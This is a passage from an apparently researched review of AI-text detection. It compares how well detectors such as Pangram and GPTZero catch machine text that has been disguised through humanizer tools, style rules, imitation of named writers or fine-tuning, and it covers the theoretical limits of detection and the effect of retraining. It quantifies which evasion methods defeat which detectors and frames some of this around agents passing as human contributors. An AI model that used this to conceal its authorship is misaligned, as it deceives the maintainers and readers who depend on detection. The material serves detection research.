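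$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With 707 features, the classifier scored 96.6% overall. That score overstates how well it detected disguised writing, because most of the passages were regular ones, which it rarely got wrong. It correctly labelled 83% of the imitations and 86% of the obfuscations. When Afroz and colleagues gave a classifier only nine simple measures, it correctly labelled 44% of the imitations and 33% of the obfuscations.

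The features that best identified disguised writing were mostly function words and careless spellings. People hiding their style wrote "alot", "theres" and "cuz" more than usual, while the signs of imitation included "beneath", "atop", "she" and "herself". The last two suggest that the classifier may have learned to recognise the assignment, since all the imitators had narrated a day in the third person and all the obfuscators had described a neighbourhood. Afroz and colleagues reply that it did about as well without the features tied to content, but this only partly answers the concern, because "she" counts as a function word and is common in third-person stories.

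They ran a more informative test on winning entries from annual contests for imitating Ernest Hemingway and William Faulkner. The classifier trained on the McCarthy imitations labelled only 57% of these entries as imitations. A classifier trained on the contest entries and genuine passages by both novelists reached an F-measure of 88.6% on the imitations. Skilled imitators also left traces, but a classifier needed examples of that kind of disguise to detect most of the imitations. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) argue in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, a survey of this research, that deception itself leaves no stylistic trace that is consistent across topics.

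Disguise can also fail because it leaves much of the original style unchanged. Afroz and colleagues recount how Kacmarcik and Gamon saw through their own alterations to the *Federalist Papers* using a technique called unmasking. The researcher trains a classifier to tell two texts apart, removes the features it relied on most, and repeats the process with the features that remain. Accuracy falls slowly if two people wrote the texts, because the texts differ in many ways, but quickly if one person wrote both and disguised one, because the disguise changed only a few features.

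Software that disguises writing style leaves different traces from people who disguise their own. *A Girl Has A Name* (Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2020) studied three of these automatic obfuscators. Two came from contests that PAN, a research lab for text forensics, ran between 2016 and 2018. DS-PAN simplifies sentences and swaps in synonyms, while the other moves features such as sentence length and punctuation towards the average of a large collection of texts. The third, Mutant-X, tries many small word changes and keeps the ones that best confuse an attribution system.

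To find the traces, Mahmood and colleagues had a language model estimate how likely each word was in its context. In one version, they sorted these probabilities, plotted them as a curve and classified the plot with an image-recognition network. Obfuscated text contained fewer likely words. Their best detectors had an average F-measure of 0.87 across essays and blog posts, while a classifier built on style counts like those Afroz and colleagues used scored between 0.49 and 0.71. The 0.87 figure is optimistic because Mahmood and colleagues tried 160 combinations of model, features and classifier and chose the best for each set of texts. Half of the combinations scored 0.72 or less.

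Obfuscated texts were somewhat easier to recognise as such if they had fooled an attribution system. The best scores for these texts were 0.95 on essays and 0.83 on blog posts, compared with 0.92 and 0.77 for obfuscated texts in general. This makes sense if fooling the system takes a lot of change, which is easier to see. On the essays, the detectors misjudged 7% of texts from the obfuscation tool DS-PAN but 72% of those from Mutant-X, which makes fewer and smaller changes.

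Probability tests count unlikely words as a sign of a human author. A clumsy rewriter would therefore make machine text look more human to such a test, but would also leave traces that a detector trained on clumsy rewriting could recognize.

### Attribution systems that learned from disguised text

Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, studied an attribution system built by someone who expects writers to disguise their style. They took 100 posts from each of 15 bloggers, using 80 per blogger to train the system and 20 to test it. They disguised the posts with DS-PAN and Mutant-X and trained the same kind of system on different mixtures of these posts. The figures are the percentage of test posts the system credited to the right blogger. Guessing would give 6.7%.

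| What the system learned from | Undisguised posts | Posts disguised by DS-PAN | Posts disguised by Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised posts | 76.7 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| DS-PAN's output | 57.3 | 68.6 | 57.3 |
| Mutant-X's output | 72.0 | 48.5 | 75.7 |
| Output of both tools | 68.3 | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| Output of both tools and undisguised posts | 66.3 | 61.2 | 68.8 |

Disguising the text cut the accuracy of a system that had not been trained on disguised writing from 76.7% to 47.5%, averaged over the two tools. Training the system on the output of both tools raised its accuracy to 66.4%. Training it only on output from the tool used to disguise the text raised accuracy further, and against Mutant-X it recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, even though Mutant-X had chosen its changes specifically to fool this type of system.

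Training on text disguised by a different tool helped much less. The system trained on DS-PAN's output gained 13 points against Mutant-X, but the one trained on Mutant-X's output scored 48.5% against DS-PAN, no better than the 50.7% it would have scored without that training. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training on disguised text always tends to help, but their table shows a gain across tools in only one direction. They accept that training helps less if obfuscators keep adopting methods the attribution system hasn't seen.

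Training on disguised posts also made the system worse at identifying undisguised ones. The system trained on all three kinds of post identified only 66.3% of the undisguised ones, about ten percentage points fewer than the system trained without any disguised posts. A detector's customers would probably notice that loss before any gain.

### A disguise kept up for years

In 2010 Thomas MacMaster, an American man, started a blog called *A Gay Girl in Damascus* under the name Amina Arraf. News organisations believed she was real, and after a post reported her abduction, thousands of people campaigned for her release. The attention exposed the hoax. MacMaster had been posting as Amina in an online discussion group since 2006 and also posted there under his own name, so Afroz and colleagues had samples of his writing in both roles.

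In the discussion group the disguise worked, and Afroz and colleagues' attribution system credited none of Amina's posts to MacMaster. On the blog, the classifier that looks for disguise flagged only 14% of the posts, which is within its normal error rate, but ordinary attribution credited 54% of them to MacMaster, ten posts to his wife, and the rest to the Amina of the discussion group. Afroz and colleagues take this as a sign that an invented style is hard to keep up over time. This is only one case, and there were only three candidate voices, two of them belonging to people already under suspicion, so the 54% would be lower in an open search.

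More text makes authors easier to identify, just as it makes AI text easier to detect. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, matched anonymous blog posts against 100,000 candidate blogs. They identified the right blog about 7.5% of the time with one anonymous post, about 20% with three, and 25% with ten. Accuracy also rose to 35% when they had 40 to 50 posts of known authorship instead of 20, according to Dark Reading's *How Anonymous Are Your Online Posts?*

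None of those bloggers were hiding, however, and a disguise changes the calculation. Suppose a feature differs on average by *d* between a writer and everybody else, and varies from word to word with a standard deviation of σ. Over *n* words, treated as independent, the average lies this many standard errors from everybody else's:

$$\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

If disguise halves *d*, the reader needs four times as much text to be equally sure, such as 2,000 words instead of 500. If it cuts *d* to a fifth, the reader needs 25 times as much. If it removes the difference completely, no amount of text helps. More text therefore helps against an incomplete disguise, and the studies above suggest that people's disguises are usually incomplete.

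### Four predictions for machine text

If an agent that follows a style instruction is like a person hiding their style, this research predicts four things.

1. **A detector that does not adapt loses much of its accuracy.** Every study above with an unprepared system found a large drop. A detector that learned from ordinary chatbot prose should miss many more texts once agents receive instructions to write differently. The replication suggests that the drop will look bigger than it is if researchers compare disguised text on one task with plain text on another. A fair test gives the same agent the same task with and without the instruction.

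2. **Disguise leaves traces that a detector trained on disguised text can learn.** A humanizer should have habits of its own, and a detector's maker who collects enough of its output should recover much of the lost accuracy. The recovery should be best against the tools in the collection and unreliable against others, and it may cost some accuracy on undisguised text.

3. **Imitation succeeds on the features the imitator attends to and fails on others.** McCarthy's imitators fooled systems that relied on a few measures more often than one that tracked 557 features. A file of style rules should likewise remove the words and punctuation it lists, and leave grammatical habits, the spread of vocabulary and the order of ideas mostly alone.

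4. **More text from one source restores accuracy.** A maintainer who looks at everything an account has written should be able to judge it better than one who looks at a single pull request description. This prediction has the weakest support, because none of these studies disguised the same writers' work at several lengths and measured the difference. It rests on undisguised blogs, one hoax and the arithmetic of averages.

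Researchers have since run tests on language models that bear most directly on the predictions about unprepared detectors and retraining.

### Where the analogy is weak

These studies test whether a system can identify which person wrote a text, and most of them give it a short list that includes the right answer. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. An AI detector has to distinguish text written by any model, including models its maker has never seen, from text written by any person, so the studies' results can't be used to estimate its error rates. A fall in accuracy from 40% to 20% among ten candidates gives no estimate of a false negative rate, and an attribution system that always names somebody has no false positive rate in the sense that matters to an accused student.

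A person's writing habits can last for decades, but companies replace their models every few months, so an AI detector can go out of date even if nobody disguises anything. However, the detector's maker can use a public model to generate another million words, with and without disguise, and can run the same humanizer on the output. The whistleblower's employer can't ask his staff for that much writing. This makes the recovery in the second prediction more likely for popular tools than for a private file of instructions.

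The two kinds of writer also have different goals. A whistleblower succeeds if nobody can identify her, and she may not care that her letter looks disguised. An agent posing as a person fails as soon as a reader recognises disguised machine text, so traces of disguise are a bigger problem for the agent. These traces are also weaker evidence of machine authorship than they seem. They show only that software altered the text, and a person who runs their own writing through a rewriting tool may leave the same ones.

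The people in these experiments were amateurs paid a few dollars for about an hour's work, and the automatic tools were crude. Mutant-X turned "What was the first print run?" into "What was the ane print run?", an error readers would notice without a classifier. Current language models rewrite fluently, so their output may not show the lack of smoothness that Mahmood and colleagues measured. An agent can also apply the same instructions to its hundredth text as carefully as to its first, which MacMaster apparently could not. But any habit the instructions miss will turn up in all hundred texts, and recurring habits are the easiest to find by averaging.

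## Do today's detectors catch text written to sound human?

Commercial detectors catch nearly all undisguised machine text in English, so a large drop on disguised text would support the first prediction, that a detector loses much of its accuracy when its maker has not adapted it to the disguise.

In 2025, Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on machine text that had not been disguised. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres ranging from Amazon reviews to novels, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a matching set. With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages and missed 1 to 3% of the machine ones, depending on the model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed at most 3%. Originality.ai, a third commercial detector, wrongly flagged only 0.1% but missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's texts. Tuning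 its threshold to each genre cut its misses to under 5%. The fourth detector, a free classifier that OpenAI trained on the output of its old GPT-2 model, wrongly flagged 95% of the human passages.

In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero judged all 200 human texts correctly, but the sample is small enough that a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would also get all 200 right about one time in twenty. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain no machine text. The same detector caught only 71% of machine text in languages other than English, so machine text in those languages may not need to sound human to escape detection.

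General-purpose models can now detect AI text too. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the best closed models match trained detectors when asked who wrote a text, and they almost never mistake human writing for AI. They flag a higher share of supposedly human text when it is newer, but nobody can be sure who wrote those texts.

Pangram Labs claims that its detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human text and misses 0.34% of machine text, according to Ronacher's *Interpreting Pangram* (2026). Pangram sells the detector, so these figures need outside support. Its *AI Detector* page advertises two university studies, from Maryland and Chicago, in which its software did best. The Maryland study, by Russell and colleagues, used free credits from Pangram and GPTZero. Jabarian and Imas, who wrote the Chicago study, declare no financial ties to the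 subject.

### Asking for human-sounding text

The mildest way to disguise AI text is to add a line to the prompt asking the model to sound human. The only prompt that Jabarian and Imas print asks the model to "be clear and human-like". They label it as the prompt for the older GPT-3.5, so they may have given the newer models a different one. If they used the same wording, the low miss rates above are for text from models that were asked to sound human.

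Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to write new abstracts from full research articles, using natural prose. Pangram missed fewer than 3% of the results and GPTZero about 15%. The researchers also had Gemini rewrite existing human abstracts to sound more human-like. As described earlier, this light editing led Pangram to flag most of the older abstracts.

Pangram and GPTZero don't react consistently to polishing. Karr and colleagues found Pangram more likely to flag polished text, but in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram labelled 74.7% of AI-polished human reviews as human, while GPTZero labelled only 10.5% as human.

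A long list of rules works better than a single request. The test here that most resembles an agent loading a skill like Chen's *Humanizer* is the one in which Russell and colleagues told o1-pro to get past a detector that was following their guidebook of AI habits. The table shows what percentage of o1-pro's ordinary and disguised articles the detector caught. Each figure is based on 30 articles.

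| Detector | Ordinary prompt | Told to avoid the guidebook's habits |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 100 | 90 |
| GPTZero | 77 | 47 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 87 | 23 |
| Binoculars | 73 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 57 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, given the guidebook | 80 | 3 |

Detection rates fell far more for both probability tests than for the two trained classifiers, Pangram and GPTZero, perhaps because the instructions push the model towards words to which another model assigns low probability. The last row bears on the third prediction, that a disguise removes only the features it targets. Given the guidebook, GPT-4o caught most of the ordinary articles but only one of the 30 disguised ones, so o1-pro had largely removed the listed habits. Pangram still caught 27 of the 30, presumably from unlisted patterns. With so few articles, the gap between 100% and 90% could be chance, but the probability tests'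 drops are too large to be.

Prompting a model to write as an invented persona seems to hide AI authorship less well than cruder tricks. In *Fake It ’Til You Make It Human*, Creo, Hormazábal-Lagos and colleagues (2025) entered four disguises in a contest for evading detectors. Persona prompts fooled the detectors least of the four, though still far more than the contest's undisguised baseline, which came from a different model.

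### Humanizer tools

Jabarian and Imas also put every machine passage through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer, at its default setting. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages for any combination of genre and model, and none of the novels or résumés. Originality.ai missed between 2 and 21%, and GPTZero between 26 and 77%. The rewrites were often poor. In one printed example, a news story about a state senate voting down a training bill, the humanized version blames "a recent court loss" that never happened. Another rewrite added a recommendation from a "Council of Mayo Clinic" to a short note on respectful language.

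Karr and colleagues got nearly the opposite result for Pangram. They used a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, on Gemini's versions of 642 research abstracts:

| Publication years | Detector | Missed before humanizing | Missed after humanizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–15 | Pangram | 19.4% | 98.5% |
| 2013–15 | GPTZero | 44.2% | 96.0% |
| 2023–25 | Pangram | 13.5% | 96.6% |
| 2023–25 | GPTZero | 38.4% | 96.1% |

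Most of the misses before humanizing came from the light rewrites of human abstracts, which arguably shouldn't count as machine-written. But these rewrites don't explain the misses after humanizing, because Pangram's average score for the 2023–25 abstracts was then 0.03 to 0.04 for all three kinds of text, including abstracts that Gemini had written from scratch. Using both detectors together would catch at most about 7% of the humanized texts, even if they never flagged the same one. Karr and colleagues also asked GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model, to judge the texts. Humanizing hardly changed its miss rate, but its judgments were of little use because it had also flagged 47% of the human abstracts from before ChatGPT.

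Several differences could explain why Pangram did so well in one study and so badly in the other. The studies used different humanizers, and the Undetectable AI version was newer. Academic abstracts are shorter and more uniform than novels. Thresholds may also matter, because Jabarian and Imas tuned some of Pangram's thresholds to their own texts, down to 0.002 for restaurant reviews, while Karr and colleagues used 0.5 throughout. Pangram had given Karr and colleagues access to its software, but their result was still unfavorable to Pangram.

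Another set of detection rates falls in between. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a table that appears to come from the company's own research. Pangram's standard model caught 73% of humanized text, compared with 35% for GPTZero and 30% for Binoculars. The company also lists a much better score for a version built with humanizers in mind, but that score is a test of retraining.

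A detector's success against one humanizer is weak evidence that it will catch text from another. A user who wants to evade detection can try several tools and keep whichever works, while the detector's customer usually doesn't know which tool the writer used.

False positive rates of nearly zero make a flag strong evidence even when disguise is common, but they do nothing for the texts that pass. In the earlier example of 1,000 contributions, 300 of them machine-written, suppose every machine-written one went through a humanizer as effective as Undetectable AI was on recent abstracts. Pangram would catch about 10 and miss 290. At a false positive rate of 0.01% it would probably flag none of the 700 human ones. A maintainer could trust the 10 flags, but among the unflagged contributions the machine-written share would be

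$$\frac{290}{290 + 700} \approx 29\%$$

compared with 30% before anyone ran the detector. Without any disguise, and with a 2% miss rate, it would be below 1%.

Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanizer preserved the abstracts' meaning. Humanizers often altered numbers and names in Wang and colleagues' tests, so some of the abstracts that evaded detection may no longer have described the research correctly.

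### Imitating a named writer

A prompt to copy a particular person's style gives the model an example to follow rather than a list of things to avoid. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) had Gemini rewrite 991 AI-generated answers to everyday questions about things like wine pairing and job searches. Each prompt named one of 55 authors to imitate and included an excerpt of that author's work. The researchers scored the original and rewritten answers with the AI detector of QuillBot, a company that sells writing software.

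The detector's median score fell from 100% to 0%, and its mean from 67.9% to 11.2%. Two thirds of the rewrites scored exactly 0%, including every rewrite in the style of ten authors, among them Haruki Murakami and George Monbiot. But rewrites in the style of six authors still averaged more than 50%: Maria Popova, Fareed Zakaria, Melanie Mitchell, Wendy Smith, Rebecca Goldstein and Brian Greene.

Ameen and colleagues acknowledge that this establishes little. They used one detector, which already missed many of the original answers, scoring 269 of them below 20%. They did not test a plain request to "sound human", so there is no way to tell how much of the drop came from the author's style and how much from rewriting in general. They changed the prompt during the study, did the rewriting by hand in a chat window and did not record which version of Gemini they used. They also did not check whether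 the rewrites kept the original meaning. The rewrites had a median length of 428 words, against 92 for the answers, and usually turned an answer into an essay. The 2022 replication in stylometry showed that a change of task can exaggerate the effect of a disguise, which may have happened here.

Copying explains part of the drop in scores. Ameen and colleagues measured what share of each rewrite's five-word sequences also appeared in the author's excerpt. Rewrites with a share above 20% had an average score of 1.5%, while those with a share below 5% averaged 15.2%. When a detector passes the heavily copied texts, it is partly scoring sentences that a person wrote. But copying can't explain the whole drop, because even the rewrites with little copying scored far lower than the originals.

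Jaeho Lee's July 2026 test for the research group Epoch AI compared AI text written with and without a person's style to imitate, a comparison that Ameen and colleagues lacked. Lee showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by each of 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and asked for a new piece in the same style. The same model then wrote about the same topic from a basic prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". The passages were about 500 words long, and Lee used each detector's own verdict at its default setting.

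| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Missed, basic prompt | Missed, imitation | Missed, imitation of scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 | 29 of 99 |

Imitation therefore raised the miss rate from almost nothing to between 10 and 18%, a far smaller increase than QuillBot caused. Epoch AI's summary rounds that range to about one in five, which fits only Originality.ai. Some of Pangram's and GPTZero's misses were "mixed" verdicts, meaning they judged the text part human and part machine. If those count as catches, Pangram missed 6% and GPTZero 9%.

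The two studies disagree about which styles best hide machine authorship. Ameen and colleagues found that the six authors whose styles stayed detectable mostly write explanatory prose about ideas, science or policy, while those whose styles reached 0% tend to be personal and anecdotal. They suggest that QuillBot's detector may treat measured explanation as machine-like whoever wrote it. Lee found nearly the reverse, with all three detectors having the most trouble with imitations of scientists and almost none with fiction. Both findings could be right, since scientific papers differ from popular essays, but it's also possible that detectors miss different styles and that no style evades detection in general.

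Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, measured whether a model's imitation of a person's writing resembled that person's real writing, which AI detectors don't measure. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with consistent styles, gave six models one sample of a reviewer's writing, and asked for a new review in that style. Some prompts were simple and others gave detailed guidance on style. To score the results, they used a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same person end up close together. Two reviews by the same person were on average 0.20 apart, and two by different people 0.37. They counted an imitation as successful if it came within 0.26 of the person's real writing.

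Most of the models struggled to imitate the human reviewers. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the sample far more than human authors reuse their own. Most models' imitations clustered largely apart from the real reviews, and a classifier could distinguish the human reviews from each model's. This supports the third prediction quite well, since the models kept their own preferences in vocabulary and phrasing even when imitating someone else. An author's distinctiveness did not reliably predict how well the models did, but consistent authors were easier to imitate.

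Gemini copied text in both of these studies, and in Lee's test Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations but only 5% of Claude's and GPT-5.5's. If Gemini also copied from the five sample passages in Lee's test, some of those misses would be Pangram correctly classifying human sentences, but Lee doesn't report checking for this.

Comparing a text with a person's real writing can expose an imitation that an AI detector misses. This matters to a teacher who has a student's earlier essays, or a company whose employee receives an odd email from the boss. How well the comparison works depends on the effort behind the imitation. Gupta and Ishihara cite one study in which simple prompts failed to fool systems that check whether two texts have the same author, and another in which more elaborate attacks succeeded up to 78% of the time.

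### Training a model on one writer's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested two ways of getting AI to write literary excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini wrote some from instructions and examples, which affect a model only within one conversation. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT, which means they changed the model itself by training it further on the author's complete works.

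Pangram caught 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero caught 91% and 0%. Neither wrongly flagged any human excerpts at the strict threshold of 0.9. This is by far the biggest failure of a good detector on text that no separate tool had rewritten. Anand and colleagues' work suggests the probable reason, which is that detectors mostly respond to the style that companies train into chatbots, and 450-word excerpts from a model fine-tuned on novels no longer have it. Chakrabarty and colleagues found, for instance, that the fine-tuned excerpts had a much lower density of clichés than the prompted ones.

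Training a model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, and how much an author had published made little difference to how much readers liked the result. But the test covered only one model from 2024 and one kind of writing. An agent that writes documentation isn't imitating a novelist, and none of these studies fine-tuned a model on a developer's pull requests. A company could presumably try something similar with years of its staff's emails.

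### People as judges

Experienced readers did better than most software against the guidebook disguise. Russell and colleagues had five frequent users of language models judge 60 articles in that round, half of them disguised, and the majority vote was right on all 60. Individual readers made more mistakes. One caught 27 of the 30 disguised articles but labeled 7 of the 30 human articles as AI-written, up from 2 in the round before. Another caught none of the disguised articles. The readers rated their own confidence as low as possible in 15% of verdicts, so they had noticed that the task was harder.

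The readers had advantages that most people wouldn't have. They had supplied the clues for the guidebook, so they may have known which signs to stop relying on. They had also read 240 articles in the earlier rounds, though nobody told them which of their answers were wrong. Five readers at $2 a text cost $10 per article, while Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's average fee at about two cents. A project could afford to have people check a handful of suspicious contributions, but not every contribution.

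Readers without that experience were already close to chance on undisguised text, so disguising it can lower their accuracy only a little. Gupta and Ishihara also cite studies in which people failed to notice that a model had imitated an individual author.

Chakrabarty and colleagues instead asked readers which of two excerpts was better written and which was truer to the author's style. The readers didn't know that one excerpt in each pair came from a machine. Twenty-eight had trained at leading American creative writing programmes, and 516 were college-educated members of the public. The trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts when the machine had only been prompted. According to the study's statistical model, when the machine had been fine-tuned, they chose its excerpt 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style, and the general readers did so 70% and 80% of the time.

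People can prefer a text and still suspect that a machine wrote it, so these preferences aren't direct evidence about detection. But the more likely Pangram rated a prompted excerpt to be machine-written, the less the trained writers liked it. This pattern was much weaker among general readers, and fine-tuning removed most of the penalty. Trained writers seem to dislike some of the same features that the software detects.

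### Short messages and other gaps

Agents mostly write short things, such as commit notes, review comments and replies to maintainers. The closest test is Jabarian and Imas's set of undisguised reviews, blog posts and news items under 50 words. Pangram missed at most 7% of these except in news, where it missed 22% of Claude Opus 4's texts and 11% of Gemini's. Those news rates seem to come from about nine texts per model, which would mean two misses for Claude and one for Gemini. GPTZero missed up to 20% of the short reviews and up to 44% of the short news items.

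Even these figures may overstate how well the detectors work. One of the printed short passages, by Claude Sonnet 4, is a refusal. The human original was a tasteless joke, and the model replied that it would rather not write something hurtful and offered other wordplay. Any detector should catch that, and a maintainer who got such a reply from an agent would probably recognize it without one.

None of these studies tested short messages that an agent wrote while doing a task, with or without a style instruction. Disguised short messages are probably hard to detect, because short texts are harder to judge and disguise makes long ones harder. But working messages also contain file names, error reports and other details that could help or hinder a detector, and the results above don't show which.

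The table gives the share of machine text that each kind of detector caught. A dash marks a pairing that none of these studies tested. The rows come from different texts, models and years, so small differences between them mean little.

| Disguise | Commercial classifiers | Probability tests | General-purpose model as judge | Experienced readers, by majority vote | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
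| None, in English | Pangram 97–100%, GPTZero 77–100% | Binoculars 73–100% | Best models level with classifiers by late 2026 | 97–100% | Jabarian and Imas; Russell and colleagues; Epoch AI; *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* |
| Request for natural prose | Pangram 97%, GPTZero about 85% | – | – | – | Karr and colleagues |
| Rules against known AI habits | Pangram 90%, GPTZero 47% | Fast-DetectGPT 23%, Binoculars 7% | 0–20%, with 2024 models | 100% | Russell and colleagues |
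| StealthGPT | Pangram 95–100%, Originality.ai 79–98%, GPTZero 23–74% | – | – | – | Jabarian and Imas |
| Undetectable AI | Pangram 2–3%, GPTZero 4% | – | No usable result | – | Karr and colleagues |
| Imitation of a named writer from samples | Pangram 90%, GPTZero 89%, Originality.ai 82%; QuillBot scored 8% of rewrites at 50% or more | – | – | – | Epoch AI; Ameen and colleagues |
| Training on one writer's books | Pangram 3%, GPTZero 0% | – | – | – | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
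| Short messages by agents, with any disguise or none | – | – | – | – | – |

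## Does disguise keep working once detectors are retrained?

Most of the misses described so far came from detectors that had not been trained on the disguise in question. A detector's maker can respond by subscribing to the humanizer and training on its output. The stylometry research predicted that this would recover much of the lost accuracy, and that more text from one source would also help. Both predictions assume that disguised machine text still differs from human writing in some way a detector could learn.

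### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to any detector, however it is trained. The limit depends on how far apart human and machine text are, measured by total variation distance (TV). For any property a text might have, such as containing a semicolon, there is a gap between the share of machine texts that have it and the share of human texts that do. TV is the largest such gap for any property, however complicated. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if some property separates them perfectly.

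A detector's verdict is one such property, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch no more than 21% of machine texts. Applying this limit at every possible threshold gives a ceiling on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one:

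$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

For a TV of 0.2, the upper bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, not far above guessing. For a TV of 0.5, it is 0.875, so even the best detector would misrank at least one pair in eight.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to fall as models improve and as people train them to mimic particular writers. They offered some evidence from simulations and estimates, but TV is hard to measure for real text. A detector's catch rate minus its false positive rate can't exceed TV, so a good detector's results give a minimum for it. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram caught at least 97% of undisguised passages and flagged no human ones, so TV was about 0.97 or more for those passages. Two years after the proof, ordinary machine text was still far from the range where the ceiling on detection matters.

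A detector's failure, however, doesn't show that TV is small, since a different detector might still find the difference. In one of Sadasivan and colleagues' own experiments, repeated paraphrasing cut the AUROC of a probability test from 0.965 to 0.252, which is much worse than guessing. The test was ranking paraphrased machine text as more human than the human text. Reversing its ranking would give 0.748, which requires a TV of at least 0.29. The paraphrased text had moved past the human range, and a maker who knew this could train a detector to flag text beyond that range as well.

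### One message against an account's history

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the ceiling but argue it is too pessimistic because it applies to a single sample. Someone checking whether a bot runs a Twitter account can read hundreds of its posts. If each post differs slightly from human writing, the differences add up, and TV for the whole collection approaches 1. They prove that the number of samples needed grows with 1/δ², where δ is the TV for one sample.

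Suppose some feature appears in 60% of an agent's messages and 40% of human ones, a gap of 0.2. Among 200 messages, the expected counts are 120 and 80. A reader who flags every account with more than 100 will rarely be wrong, because a count would have to stray at least 20 from its expected value. A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance of that:

$$\text{each error} \le e^{-n\delta^2/2} = e^{-200 \times 0.04 / 2} = e^{-4} \approx 1.8\%$$

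A gap of 0.1 would take 800 messages to give the same guarantee, and a gap of 0.05 would take 3,200.

This calculation treats the 200 messages as independent, but the sentences of a real passage share a topic, a prompt and a tone, so a writer who hedges in one is likely to hedge in the next. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a version for dependent samples, in which the number of samples needed rises with the strength of the dependence and the size of each dependent group. By a rule of thumb from survey statistics, 200 sentences in groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, carry about as much information as 200/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or 30, independent ones. The error bound then rises from 1.8% to 55%, which guarantees almost nothing.

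A single pull request description is one such group, so a maintainer gains less from its tenth sentence than the formula suggests. An account's history is much better evidence because it covers different tasks on different days, but it all comes from one writer, and the 40% figure is an average over people. Someone who happens to use the feature in 58% of their messages would have about 116 in 200, and the reader would flag them almost every time. Collecting more of their messages would only make the reader more confident in the wrong answer. The theory is about telling machine text from human text in general, and an accused person's writing may not be typical.

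Chakraborty and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly with models that are now old. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two from the same kind of source. If the scores followed a bell curve, a second independent text would raise it only to about 0.81, so the way they built the pairs may have helped. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still did better on longer texts.

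### Training on humanized text

Pangram Labs directly tested the retraining prediction in *DAMAGE*. Its researchers trained two versions of a classifier that differed only in that one was also trained on humanized text. That text made up only 0.68% of the training set, because most humanizers cap how much a subscriber can process each month, so the researchers repeated it 18 times. They then tested both versions and three outside detectors on student essays, many by second-language writers. The outside detectors were GPTZero, Binoculars and RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphrasing tool.

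| Detector | Humanized texts caught, default threshold | Human texts wrongly flagged, default threshold | Humanized texts caught when 5% of human texts are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without humanized training text | 73.1% | 0.3% | 95.7% |
| Classifier with humanized training text | 97.5% | 3.4% | 98.3% |
| GPTZero | 34.5% | 1.5% | 60.0% |
| Binoculars | 29.7% | 5.4% | 28.2% |
| RADAR | 79.3% | 51.9% | 5.1% |

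At the default threshold, the retrained detector caught 24 more humanized texts in every hundred, but it also wrongly flagged human texts about twelve times as often. In a project with 700 human contributors, that would mean 24 wrongly flagged people instead of 2. When both thresholds are set so that each version flags 5% of human texts, the gain shrinks to less than three percentage points. Most of the improvement at the default threshold therefore came from the detector becoming more likely to flag any text.

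The researchers sorted 19 humanizers and paraphrasers into tiers by the quality of their output and trained only on the best tier. Including the worse ones pushed the false positive rate to 6%, presumably because clumsy machine prose resembles clumsy human prose. They report that the trained version also did better on humanizers it had never seen, a better result than the stylometry research predicted. However, the worst tier included Undetectable AI, which later got nearly every text past Pangram in Karr and colleagues' test. If Pangram's commercial detector was trained the same way, this omission may be part of the reason, though Undetectable AI may also have changed since.

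The company also trained its own humanizer to get past the new classifier. Without further training, the classifier still caught 93.2% of the humanizer's output. This was a single attempt, and the company had an interest in its failing.

### Evaders who adapt as well

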